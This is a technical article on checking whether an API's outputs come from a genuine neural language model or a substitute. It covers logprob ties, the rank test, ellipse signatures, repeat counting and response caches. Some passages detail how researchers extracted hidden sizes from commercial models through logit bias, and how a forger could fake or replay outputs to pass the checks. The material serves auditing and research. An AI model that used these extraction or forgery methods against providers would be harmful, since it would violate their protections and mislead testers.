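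Ties can also come from the way a network stores its numbers. Many services use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores only seven bits for a number's digits, according to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026). Between 16 and 32, it can therefore represent only multiples of 1/8. With a slope of 1.6, the top 2,000 logits cover a range of about 12, so if they all lie between 16 and 32, they share only about 100 different values. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports exact ties at this precision and uses a 32-bit output layer for every analysis of the gaps between logits.

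The gaps between tied groups could reveal which kind of system produced the distribution. In the bfloat16 example, the logits differ by multiples of 1/8, whereas unsmoothed counts produce logprobs that differ by logarithms of simple ratios, such as ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for "mat" and "floor". This check needs precise logprobs at a known temperature.

### What smoothing hides

Add-one smoothing removes the zeros but keeps the ties. In the example, the 99,997 unseen tokens still share one value, and a line through the top 2,000 logprobs has a slope of 0.01 and an R² of 0.05, so this model would be easy to identify from its rank plot. But a provider would have little reason to use add-one smoothing, because it gives 99.99% of the probability to tokens that never followed the context. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, found that it performs poorly,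 while a more flexible form of interpolation, whose weights depend on the counts, consistently performs well.

Interpolation hides more of the original counts. "The" and "sofa" no longer have equal probabilities, every token that occurs in the text has a nonzero probability, and the probabilities are no longer multiples of 1/7. "Mat" is still almost exactly twice as likely as "floor", because both words' overall frequencies are too low to change the ratio much, but mixing in counts from several shorter contexts would obscure this ratio too.

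Some ties remain if the text is small. In a text of a million tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 can have at most 1,414 different counts, because the smallest 1,415 different counts (0, 1, 2 and so on) add up to more than a million. Many tokens must therefore share a count, and those with equal counts that never followed "landed on the" still tie. With 5 billion tokens of text, every token in the vocabulary could have its own count.

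The slope doesn't distinguish the interpolated model from a trained network either. If the tokens' overall frequencies are inversely proportional to their ranks, as Zipf's law roughly predicts for words, a line through the model's top 2,000 logprobs has a slope of about 1.1 and an R² of 0.98. At a temperature of 0.7, the slope rises to about 1.5, which is within the range for trained networks.

A simpler repair, backoff, uses a shorter context whenever a token never followed the longer one. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary backoff needs a further correction to give a valid probability distribution. Without it, any positive score for "sofa" in the example would leave a different trace, a total above 1, because the three fractions already add up to 1. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used an uncorrected version, "stupid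 backoff", to calculate its n-gram scores. A tester with the full list of probabilities could spot the excess by adding them up, but a provider can remove it by dividing every score by the total.

Taking a weighted average of count-based probabilities and a neural network's also hides the zeros, because the network gives every token a positive probability. Liu and colleagues did this to improve their count-based model's predictions.

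### An untested detector

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether slopes, ties or zeros can detect a substitute, so their false positive rates and power are unknown. Narashiman and colleagues compared language models with random noise but not with n-gram models or any other working substitute. Their models were also small and had only basic pretraining, so the reported range of slopes may not hold for much larger commercial chat models.

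*TokenPrint* (2026) describes a related method that compares which tokens models rank highest after a set of prompts. It doesn't measure how steeply the probabilities fall, and it needs access to the model's internal values. It is meant to show which models share an origin, not whether a system is a network.

A proper test of the slope would have to include well-smoothed n-gram models trained on large amounts of text. It would use the same prompts and the same number of top tokens for the n-gram models as for the networks, and allow any temperature for the n-gram models.

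## Geometric limits that the last layer places on outputs

A well-smoothed n-gram model can produce a single distribution that looks just like a network's, but matching a network across thousands of prompts is harder because the network computes every distribution with the same last layer. Narashiman and colleagues sorted each distribution separately, without tracking which token had which logit. Tests of the last layer match each logit to its token and compare the distributions with one another.

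### Five tokens in two dimensions

Each logit in the toy network is the product of a token's vector and the hidden vector h. If the token vectors form the rows of a matrix W, with one row per token and d columns, the whole list of logits is

z = W h = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d

Here w₁ is the first column of W and h₁ is the first entry of h. The columns are the same for every prompt, and only the d entries of h change. Every logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns, so all logit vectors lie in a space of at most d dimensions, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

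A tester sees logprobs, which differ from the logits by an amount that is the same for every token but varies between prompts. The tester can remove this offset by subtracting the average logprob over the vocabulary from each logprob. This centring gives the same result as centring the logits. It changes the columns of W but not their number, so the centred logprobs also span at most d dimensions. Some models add a fixed bias to each token's logit, which can add one more dimension.

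For example, we can add two tokens to the toy network's three, "sofa" with the vector (−1, 1) and "the" with (−2, −1). Each column of W then adds up to zero, so the centred logprobs equal the logits. Prompts A, B and C have the hidden vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, −1).

| Token | Token's vector | Logprob, A | Centred, A | Centred, B | Centred, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (0, 1) | −0.63 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
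| floor | (1, 0) | −1.63 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| roof | (2, −1) | −2.63 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| sofa | (−1, 1) | −1.63 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| the | (−2, −1) | −6.63 | −4 | −5 | −1 |

In every row, C equals B minus A. A tester who has A and B needs only two values from C to predict the other three. The values for "mat" and "floor" fix the weights at −1 for A and 1 for B, and those weights give 3, −2 and −1 for the remaining tokens. Without the constraint, centred lists of five numbers could fill four dimensions.

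### Why counts break the limit

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, named this limit the softmax bottleneck and studied its effect on accuracy. If the true logprobs of a language span many more than d dimensions, a network with this last layer must get the probabilities wrong in some contexts, however good its other layers are. They suspected that real language needs far more dimensions than the few hundred that networks then had, perhaps as many as there are tokens. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so their evidence was indirect. A network they designed to escape the limit had a perplexity of 54.4 on a standard test text, compared with 57.3 for a slightly larger ordinary network (lower is better).

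Yang and colleagues note in passing that the limit doesn't apply to n-gram models, which is useful to a tester. An n-gram model keeps separate counts for each context, so the counts after "landed on the" need not be a mixture of the counts after other phrases. Even after smoothing, different contexts boost different tokens, so each new context usually adds a dimension.

The prompts need different endings for this to work, because those that share their last few tokens produce identical distributions and add no dimensions.

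### The rank test

The rank of a set of vectors is the number of dimensions it spans. In March 2024, two teams independently published ways to measure rank from a model's outputs, and their methods amount to the same five steps.

1. Send more prompts than the hidden size could plausibly be. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found that about 1,000 more than d is enough. If d is unknown, the tester can keep adding prompts until the rank stops rising.
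2. Record the logprobs of the same tokens for every prompt. The tester doesn't need the whole vocabulary, only more than d tokens, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, point out.
3. Centre each vector over those tokens.
4. Put the vectors side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values. Each one measures how far the vectors extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and a direction that no vector uses has a singular value of zero.
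5. Sort the singular values from largest to smallest and find the biggest drop, measured as the ratio between neighbours. Rounding errors turn the zeros into small positive numbers, so the drop is steep but doesn't reach zero. The number of values before it is the estimate of d.

The three centred vectors in the toy example have singular values of 7.79, 4.17 and 0, so the estimate is 2. A substitute that gave both "roof" and "the" a centred value of 1 on prompt C would raise the third singular value to 0.82.

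Carlini and colleagues tried the test on six open models whose hidden sizes are public.

| Model | Hidden size | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The figure for GPT-2 Small is low because the model's hidden vectors barely vary along about a dozen of the 768 directions. The missing directions reappear with 64-bit arithmetic, but their singular values are much smaller than those of the other directions.

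For Pythia 1.4B, the drop appeared only after more than 2,048 prompts. A thousand vectors can't span more than a thousand dimensions, so a test with too few prompts finds no drop in any system. A tester who finds no drop has to check that the test used enough prompts before suspecting a substitute.

Storing LLaMA 7B's weights with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 did not change where the drop occurred. Rounding changes W slightly but leaves it with d columns. The test therefore correctly treats a quantized copy as a neural network of the same width.

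### Hidden sizes of commercial models

Commercial services returned at most a handful of logprobs per position even then, but many offered a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Carlini and colleagues used it to bring any token they wanted into the top five. Let R be the token that is most likely without any bias, and let y be the reported logprobs after adding a large bias B to token i. Then

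zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

(B has the wrong sign in the paper.) A top-five list holds R and four other tokens, so each request gives four logits relative to R's. With a hidden size of 4,096, this takes about 1,000 requests per prompt.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues applied this method to five of its models. They measured hidden sizes of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. They also measured two GPT-3.5 models, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 sizes.

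Finlayson and colleagues also estimated the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 distributions in February 2024 and found the drop in singular values between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, since hidden sizes are usually powers of two, and that about 500 faulty outputs had inflated the rank. A faulty output can add a dimension, but the powers-of-two argument is weak because OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536. Their data support an upper limit of about 4,650 better than they support any particular size.

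These results are now mostly of historical interest, because OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the work by Carlini and colleagues, and many of the newest commercial models return no logprobs. Logit bias can partly replace logprobs, since a tester can adjust the biases until a different token ranks first. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind recovered logits to about 18 bits of precision, using 3.7 requests per logit. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full distributions from a service that doesn't offer logit bias.

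Estimating token probabilities by sampling would take too many samples to replace direct access to them. To test a network with a hidden size of 4,096, a tester needs the probabilities of at least 4,097 tokens after each of several thousand prompts. If probability falls with rank as a power law with exponent 1.6, the token at rank 4,097 appears about once in 1.4 million samples, and the tester would need many appearances per prompt to estimate its probability.

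### Longer continuations

The last layer limits only the distribution of the next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for a similar limit on longer text. They split text into "histories" and "futures" and built an "extended logit matrix". Each row is one history, and each column is one future plus a candidate for the token after it. Each entry is the candidate token's centred logit after the model has read the history followed by the future.

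The last layer doesn't guarantee that the extended matrix has a low rank. Suppose d is 1, so every centred vector is a multiple of one fixed list. The multiplier can be any number for each combination of history and future. A grid of arbitrary numbers can have any rank up to its full size, so the extended matrix can too.

Golowich and colleagues took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They tested OLMo, Llama and Gemma models, as well as Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The singular values declined without a sharp drop, with the i-th one roughly proportional to i^(−α). For most models, α was slightly above 1/2 (0.536 for OLMo-7b).

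The threshold for α is 1/2 because the squared singular values shrink as i^(−2α), and their sum stays finite as the matrix grows only if 2α is greater than 1. Above the threshold, a fixed number of dimensions can capture 90% of that sum, or any other share below 100%, however large the matrix becomes, while below it the number must grow in proportion to the matrix. OLMo-1b had an α of only 0.374 before training, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training. Measuring α can therefore help distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, which the ordinary rank test can't do because untrained networks also pass it.

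However, an α of 0.536 is only slightly above 1/2. At that value, the theoretical bound on the relative error shrinks with the number of dimensions r as r^(−0.036), so halving the bound takes about 230 million times as many dimensions. Golowich and colleagues expect the power law to hold for much larger matrices, but they note that α tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows.

Low rank in the extended matrix is also not evidence against an n-gram model. If a model uses only the last three tokens, its predictions don't depend on the history once the future is at least three tokens long, so all the rows are identical and the matrix has rank 1. Logprobs that still depend on the history after a long future are stronger evidence of a network.

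### A simple recurrent equivalent

Golowich and colleagues also proved that the extended matrix has rank at most d, wherever the text is split, exactly when a certain simple recurrent model can generate text with the same probabilities. The model's memory is a list of d numbers. To produce a token, the model multiplies the list by a matrix, applies softmax (the only nonlinear step) and draws the token from the resulting probabilities. It then updates the list by multiplying it by a second matrix, which depends on the token drawn and its position in the text, and repeats.

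Real language models have only approximately low rank, so the recurrent model can only approximate them. A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), gives an efficient algorithm for learning such an approximation by requesting logits. It also tests a simplified version, using a rank of 4,000, on TinyStories-8M, a small network that writes children's stories. The copy wrote readable text with odd lapses, such as an upset baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

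Golowich and colleagues' mathematical guarantee doesn't yet cover real models. It requires the approximation error to fall as a high inverse power of the rank, but they found that the error for OLMo2-1b fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires about 1,000 times the rank.

The copy still matters to a tester because it ends in a matrix and a softmax, so it passes the rank test. Whether it counts as a neural network depends partly on the definition, since researchers first proposed models of this kind as recurrent networks that would be easy to interpret.

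### From a sphere to an ellipse

Nearly all current language models also normalise the hidden vector just before the last layer. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. This always gives it a length of √d, so the normalised vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying them by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse. Many models also rescale the normalised entries or add a fixed vector to them, which changes the ellipsoid's shape or position, but the result is still an ellipsoid.

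The toy example shows what this adds to the linear constraint. The hidden vectors for prompts A and B both have a length of √5. Suppose the network scaled every hidden vector to that length. The logit of "mat" is the second entry of the hidden vector, and the average of the logits of "mat" and "roof" is the first, so every output would satisfy

mat² + ((mat + roof) / 2)² = 5

Prompt A gives 4 + 1 = 5 and prompt B gives 1 + 4 = 5, but prompt C gives 1 + 1 = 2. A forger who produced C by subtracting A from B would satisfy the linear constraint but not this one.

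Another method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average entry from the hidden vector. This removes a dimension, so the ellipsoid has d − 1 dimensions instead of d. Carlini and colleagues could detect this difference from the models' outputs. When they subtracted the average output over all prompts before computing the singular values, the drop in those values came one place earlier for models with LayerNorm but did not move for models with RMSNorm. The shift appeared in the logprobs they collected from ada and babbage.

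### Checking a known ellipse and fitting an unknown one

The ellipse can serve as a signature for a particular model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) tested this in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* with Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B, gpt-oss and the second-to-last training checkpoint of Olmo 2. To check an output, they used the candidate model's last-layer weights to undo the stretching and measured how far the result was from the sphere.

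They made the comparison harder by first adjusting each output to satisfy the candidate's linear constraint, changing the probabilities of the shared tokens as little as possible, so that the models could be distinguished only by their ellipses. The output was always closest to the ellipse of the model that had produced it, by several orders of magnitude, even when the alternative was the neighbouring Olmo checkpoint. A tester can run the check without the prompt, using a single full logprob vector and the weights of the last layers, which companies with closed models keep secret.

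Without the weights, a tester would have to fit an ellipsoid to the outputs. An ellipsoid in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation. For d = 4,096, the fit needs 8.4 million outputs, whereas the rank test needs about 5,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost from OpenAI's prices in September 2025, assuming a service that returns only a few logprobs per request.

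| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | up to 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The calculation is an even greater obstacle. Solving about d² equations for d² unknowns takes time proportional to d⁶, so doubling the hidden size d multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed the fit in up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors and extrapolated to thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. They warn that this estimate is rough because it extrapolates over a billionfold increase in work. They recovered the ellipse of a smaller network, with a million parameters and a hidden size of 64. They call the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable because they haven't proved that no shortcut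 exists.

The ellipse works as an identity test for anyone who already has the model's last layers, such as a regulator to whom a company has disclosed them. It can't practically show that an unknown system is a network of some kind, because the tester would have to fit the ellipse first. The rank test can show this without a reference sample, because the tester looks for a drop at any size below both the number of prompts and the number of tokens.

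### Networks that fail the rank test

The proof of the linear constraint assumes that a single softmax produced each distribution. If a service averages the probabilities of several networks, the logprobs are logarithms of sums, which are not linear in the hidden vectors. Averaging the toy network's probabilities for prompts A and B gives centred logprobs of 1.46 for "mat" and 1.11 for "floor". The linear constraint predicts 0.75 for "roof", but the actual value is 1.62.

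Yang and colleagues designed their "mixture of softmaxes" to escape the bottleneck. It computes several hidden vectors for each prompt, turns each into a distribution and takes a weighted average of the distributions, so the rank can be arbitrarily high. Averaging the hidden vectors or the logits before a single softmax would have kept the limit. Probabilities estimated by sampling a model with hidden reasoning can also exceed the limit, because they too are averages of softmax distributions.

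If a service switches between two networks rather than averaging them, its outputs have a rank of up to the sum of the networks' hidden sizes. The test still finds a drop if the tester sends enough prompts, but the estimated hidden size matches neither network's.

A nonlinear step after the last layer also breaks the constraint. For example, a designer might replace each logit z with 30 × tanh(z / 30) to keep it below 30. This turns a logit of 3 into 2.99 and a logit of 20 into 17.5. The function is almost linear for small logits, so the drop may blur rather than vanish. Carlini and colleagues propose a more thorough version as a defence, in which the provider splits the last layer into two with a nonlinear function between them.

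Models that read and write single bytes don't have the bottleneck. There are only 256 possible bytes, fewer than the number of entries in a typical hidden vector, so the hidden size doesn't limit the rank.

Even an ordinary network can fail the test because of how the service reports its outputs. Twenty logprobs per prompt are too few to reveal a hidden size in the thousands, since 20 centred numbers span at most 19 dimensions. Rounding also adds an error to every logprob. In a matrix of 5,000 prompts by 5,000 tokens, rounding to two decimal places creates spurious singular values of up to about 0.4, which hide any real ones below that size. A provider can deliberately hide small singular values by adding noise, although too much noise makes the outputs less useful.

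Temperature does not cause this problem, because it multiplies each centred vector by a number, which leaves the rank unchanged even if the temperature varies between prompts. A constant temperature scales the whole ellipse, so all the outputs are off by the same factor.

A missing drop is therefore weak evidence that the system isn't a neural network, unless the tester knows that the system is claimed to have a standard last layer and that the service reports precise, untrimmed logprobs.

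### Other systems that pass

A clear drop is evidence of a matrix with d columns followed by a softmax, but other systems can have both. In a log-linear model, a designer picks features of the prompt, such as whether it contains a question mark or the word "cat", and gives every token a weight for each feature. A token's logit is the sum of its weights for the features present in the prompt. With 1,000 features, the logits have a rank of at most 1,000, as in a network with a hidden size of 1,000, but the model has no hidden layers. A provider could also compress an n-gram model's logprobs into 1,000 dimensions and return the approximation.

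A small lookup table also passes the rank test, because it has few distinct outputs. If a script chooses among 500 stored distributions, its outputs have a rank of at most 500, however many prompts the tester sends. The tester can detect this by checking for repeated outputs, because a network's output vectors keep differing from one another after the rank has stopped rising.

The estimated size is also easy to fake. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 by adding columns to W and feeding them random noise too weak to noticeably affect the predictions. Someone with d independent outputs from a network can also mix them, as in the toy example, to produce any number of new vectors that satisfy the network's linear constraint. Both 2024 papers applied the rank test only to systems known to be neural networks, so nobody has measured how often it would wrongly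 pass a substitute.

Neither constraint rules out replayed outputs. A logprob vector saved from a real network lies in the right subspace and on the right ellipse because the network computed it. Finlayson and colleagues describe how a forger could build a false transcript by choosing, for each word, a saved vector in which that word is the most likely token.

One defence they suggest is to compare the vectors with a database of everything the provider has produced, which could be too expensive to maintain. The other is to use programs that reconstruct a prompt from the logprobs that followed it. In a genuine transcript, the text reconstructed from each vector should match the text before it, whereas a vector saved from another conversation would produce the wrong text.

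## Finding stored answers by counting repeats

If a service doesn't report logprobs, a tester can't check for replayed logprob vectors, but can still look for a finite store of answers by sending one prompt many times and counting repeated replies.

### The birthday test

Suppose a system holds N answers to a prompt and returns one at random, each with the same probability. A sample of n replies contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the two replies in a pair match with probability 1/N. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore

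n(n − 1) / 2N

With 500 stored answers and 40 samples, this is 780 / 500 = 1.56. To avoid any repeat, the second reply must differ from the first, the third from both earlier ones, and so on. The probability of this is

(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − (n − 1)/N) ≈ e^(−n(n − 1)/2N)

Since e^(−1.56) is 0.21, the sample contains a repeat about 79% of the time (multiplying out the product exactly gives 80%). The same calculation explains why a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday, which gives the test its name.

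The number of samples needed to find a repeat grows only with the square root of the number of stored answers. A 50% chance of seeing a repeat requires 27 samples if there are 500 stored answers, and about 1,180 if there are a million.

If 100 replies are all different, the tester can reject the hypothesis that they came from a store of 1,650 or fewer answers, because a store that small would produce a repeat at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the store returns some answers more often than others, since uneven probabilities make repeats more likely. With 1,000 different replies, the limit rises to about 167,000 answers.

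The calculation assumes that the system draws each reply independently. A provider could instead go through the 500 answers in shuffled order, so that a customer would see no repeat before the 501st request.

### Unequal probabilities and unseen answers

If answer i has probability pᵢ, two replies are both answer i with probability pᵢ², so a pair matches with probability Σpᵢ². The tester can estimate this sum by dividing the number of matching pairs by the total number of pairs. Its reciprocal, 1/Σpᵢ², is the effective number of answers, which is how many equally likely answers would produce the same rate of matches.

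The effective number can be far below the true number. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) describes an image generator that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise chooses among a huge number of others. A batch of 20 contains that image at least twice about 61% of the time. The squared probabilities of the generator's images add up to about 0.01, the same as for a store of 100 equally likely images.

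The Good-Turing estimate can tell these two cases apart. It estimates the probability that the next reply will be one the tester hasn't seen yet:

unseen probability ≈ (number of answers seen exactly once) / n

Suppose 40 samples from the 500-answer store include 36 answers that appear once and two that appear twice. The estimated chance that the next reply is new is 36/40, or 90%. The true chance is 462/500, or 92.4%, because the tester has seen 38 of the 500 answers. The formula works because if the tester sets aside one of the 40 replies at random, it is new compared with the other 39 only if its answer appears once in the sample, which is true of 36 of the 40.

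I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and credited the idea largely to Alan Turing. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

The table compares a store of 100 equally likely answers with a system that gives the same reply 10% of the time and never repeats any other.

| Samples | Expected matching pairs, either system | Good-Turing estimate, store | Good-Turing estimate, favourite reply |
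|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 68% | 90% |
| 100 | 50 | 37% | 90% |
| 400 | 798 | 2% | 90% |

The Good-Turing estimate falls towards zero only for the store, as the tester runs out of new answers. The matching pairs don't distinguish the two systems.

The estimate is rough for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for any distribution. At 95% confidence, the bound is 5 percentage points for 10,000 samples, 16 for 1,000, and 83 for 40. A bound of 83 points guarantees almost nothing, although the actual error is usually much smaller.

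### Early use on image generators

Arora and Zhang designed their test for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images. Two generated images almost never match pixel for pixel, so a program picked the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and a person decided whether any were duplicates.

Arora and Zhang tested three face generators. For two of them, a batch of about 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time. The third needed a batch of about 1,000. Arora and Zhang squared these batch sizes to estimate that the first two could produce fewer than 160,000 different faces and the third about a million. The formula for equally likely images gives somewhat lower figures, 115,000 and 720,000. In a separate test on small pictures of animals and vehicles, the batch size needed ranged from 50 for frogs and cars to 500 for birds and ships.

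The paper also has a theorem that uses the repeat rate to calculate a maximum for the number of images that hold nearly all the probability. The theorem can't hold in general, because the generator with one favoured image repeats images often however many others it can produce.

All the systems in the study were neural networks. The duplicates looked quite different from the nearest training images, so the generators lacked variety but were not replaying their training data. A low effective number of outputs therefore does not prove that a system is a lookup table.

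### Tests for copied training data

Another way to look for stored answers is to compare the outputs with a collection they may have come from. Researchers have mostly done this with training data. In 2020, Casey Meehan and colleagues proposed a test that measures how far generated samples and held-out examples (real ones left out of training) are from the training set. If the generated samples are closer on average, the test indicates copying.

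However, averages can hide copying. In *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023) describe a generator that returns a training example 40% of the time and a poor imitation otherwise. The poor imitations lie so far from the training set that they cancel out the copies in the average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead look for small regions around training examples where the generator puts many times more probability than the real data do. By this definition, the generator's copying rate is 40%. They acknowledge that their test would miss a generator that stored its training images and applied a colour filter to them.

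*The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, October 2026) showed that the 2020 test also makes the opposite mistake. If a generator produces only very typical images, they lie close to all real images, including ones the generator never saw, so the test can wrongly flag it as copying. The paper proposes a replacement test.

1. Take equal numbers of training images and held-out images, ideally by splitting one pool at random before training.
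2. Count the generated samples that nearly duplicate a training image, and subtract the number that nearly duplicate a held-out image.
3. Shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" among the real images and repeat the calculation. Do this 199 times.
4. Add one to the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels, and divide by 200. The result is the p-value, and a value of 0.05 or less counts as evidence of copying.

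If the generator is not biased toward the particular images it trained on, the true labels are one more random arrangement. The false positive rate is therefore at most 5% for any sample size, which is why Majhi and Bagchi call the test exact.

They tried the old and new tests on 24 generators that copied essentially nothing and four that copied at least a fifth of their samples. Both tests caught all four, but the old test also flagged 10 of the other 24, while the new one flagged none. When they planted ten copies among 500 samples from a generator that copied essentially nothing, the new test detected them in every trial.

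A separate procedure checks single images by comparing them with control images that the model has not memorised. It certified as memorised 36 of the 61 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to have memorised, with at most 5% of certifications expected to be false. A simpler comparison with random images would have wrongly certified 596 of 2,365 controls, because a caption makes the generated picture resemble its source image even when the model hasn't memorised it.

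Common phrases cause a similar problem in text. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" without having memorised that sentence, because the name is a common placeholder. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares the probability of a continuation after its original opening with its average probability after other openings from the training data. For the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would label as memorised were merely common.

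A customer of a closed commercial model can't run any of these tests, because they all need training data, and the one by Tiwari and colleagues also needs the model's probabilities. Even with that access, the results wouldn't show whether the system is a network or a lookup table, because a network can recite a poem from its training data, and a lookup table can hold network-written replies that appear in no training set.

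### When a network repeats itself

The birthday test can wrongly flag a genuine network if the answers are short or the temperature is low, because independent draws are then more likely to match. In the toy network, two draws of the next token match with probability 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090² = 0.51 at T = 1. If every position in a longer answer had the same three probabilities, two answers of L tokens would match with probability 0.51^L. At T = 0.5, the probability of a match for one token rises to 0.77.

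| Length of answer | Effective number of answers, T = 1 | Effective number of answers, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 tokens | 29 | 3.8 |
| 20 tokens | 690,000 | 210 |
| 50 tokens | 4 × 10^14 | 640,000 |

At 20 tokens, halving the temperature makes the network repeat itself as often as a store of 210 answers.

Real models can be even more repetitive. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, sent one-word tasks in four languages to 165 models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. The tasks included naming a random number, colour or city. Even at T = 1, the most common answer typically made up 71% of a model's replies to a prompt, so two replies would match at least half the time. In 2,040 of about 6,600 model-prompt pairs, every reply was the same. For example, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times when asked for a random number between 1 and 100.

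The tester should therefore ask for long, open-ended replies, such as the history of an invented town, at the highest temperature that still gives readable text. If the service reports the logprob of each chosen token, the tester can estimate how many repeats to expect. The logprobs of a reply add up to the logarithm of its probability, and the average of these probabilities over many replies estimates Σpᵢ², the chance that two replies are identical. A reply with a total logprob of −30 has a probability of about 10^−13. If it came up twice in 40 samples, the system would almost certainly be replaying it, provided that the service reports logprobs accurately and the model does no hidden reasoning.

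### Rewording and fresh prompts

A store can avoid exact repeats by changing the wording. If each of the 500 answers has ten places where a program picks one of two synonyms, each answer has 1,024 versions, so the store can produce 512,000 different texts. The expected number of exact matches among 40 samples drops from 1.56 to 0.0015.

Grouping the replies by meaning undoes this. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the Good-Turing formula to estimate how many groups of language-model answers with the same meaning exist. The basic version divides the number of groups seen by one minus the unseen probability. If the 40 reworded replies fall into 38 groups, 36 of them with a single member, the unseen probability is 36/40 = 0.9 and the estimate is 38 / (1 − 0.9) = 380, compared with a true figure of 500. The estimate is undefined if every reply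 has its own group.

Grouping replies by meaning also causes more false alarms, because a network that answers a factual question correctly 40 times gives the same meaning 40 times. To control for this, the tester sends the prompt 40 times unchanged and 40 times with a different random ticket number in front each time. A network that tends to repeat certain replies should do so about as often in both sets, since the ticket number is irrelevant to the task. A store that looks up the exact text won't have entries for the new prompts, so it must fail or pass them to something else. Repeats that occur only with the unchanged prompt are much better evidence of storage than repeats alone.

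A store that ignores ticket numbers or matches prompts by meaning would still pass this comparison. Small edits to the prompt can expose it if they change what a correct reply must contain. For example, the tester can ask for a story about a baker who owes 4,817 crowns and repays 1,929, then change the amounts in each new prompt. The story should mention the remaining debt of 2,888 crowns, which a reply stored for different amounts would get wrong.

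### Response caches

Honest services also store answers. To save time and money, a response cache keeps a model's complete reply and returns it when the same request arrives again. A service with a cache is hard for a type test to classify, because a network generates the first reply and a lookup table supplies the later ones.

Thomas (2026) announced such a cache for OpenRouter on April 30 in *Response Caching*. According to OpenRouter's documentation, also titled *Response Caching*, the cache returns the saved reply word for word at any temperature, but with a new ID each time. It ignores extra spaces in a request, keeps replies for five minutes by default and never shares them between API keys. A tester who sends the same prompt every ten minutes would get a fresh reply each time, while one who sends it 40 times in a minute could get 40 identical replies.

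Helicone, which offers tools for developers of AI applications, lets them store up to 20 replies to a request on its standard plans and returns one at random. With 20 stored replies, the birthday calculation gives about a 93% chance of a repeat in ten samples. Developers can also tell the cache to ignore chosen fields of a request, such as a tracking number. A tester's random ticket number would have no effect in one of those fields.

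Other caches differ in how closely a new prompt must match an old one. Cloudflare's *Caching* describes a cache in which any difference in the request body normally creates a new entry. Microsoft's *Get cached responses of large language model API requests* and Google Cloud's *Get started with semantic caching policies* describe semantic caches, which convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and return a saved reply if an earlier prompt is similar enough. Semantic caches may therefore return the same stored answer to a light paraphrase.

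The OpenRouter and Cloudflare caches are off by default and label each response as a hit or a miss. The label helps a developer who calls the service directly, but someone testing a finished application may never see it, because the application doesn't have to pass it on.

### Detecting caches by timing

A stored reply usually arrives sooner than a new one. Most research on cache timing is about prompt caching, which doesn't store replies. Bruckner found that 13.4% of the requests in his study used a prompt cache, and notes that prompt caching doesn't change the probabilities of the replies.

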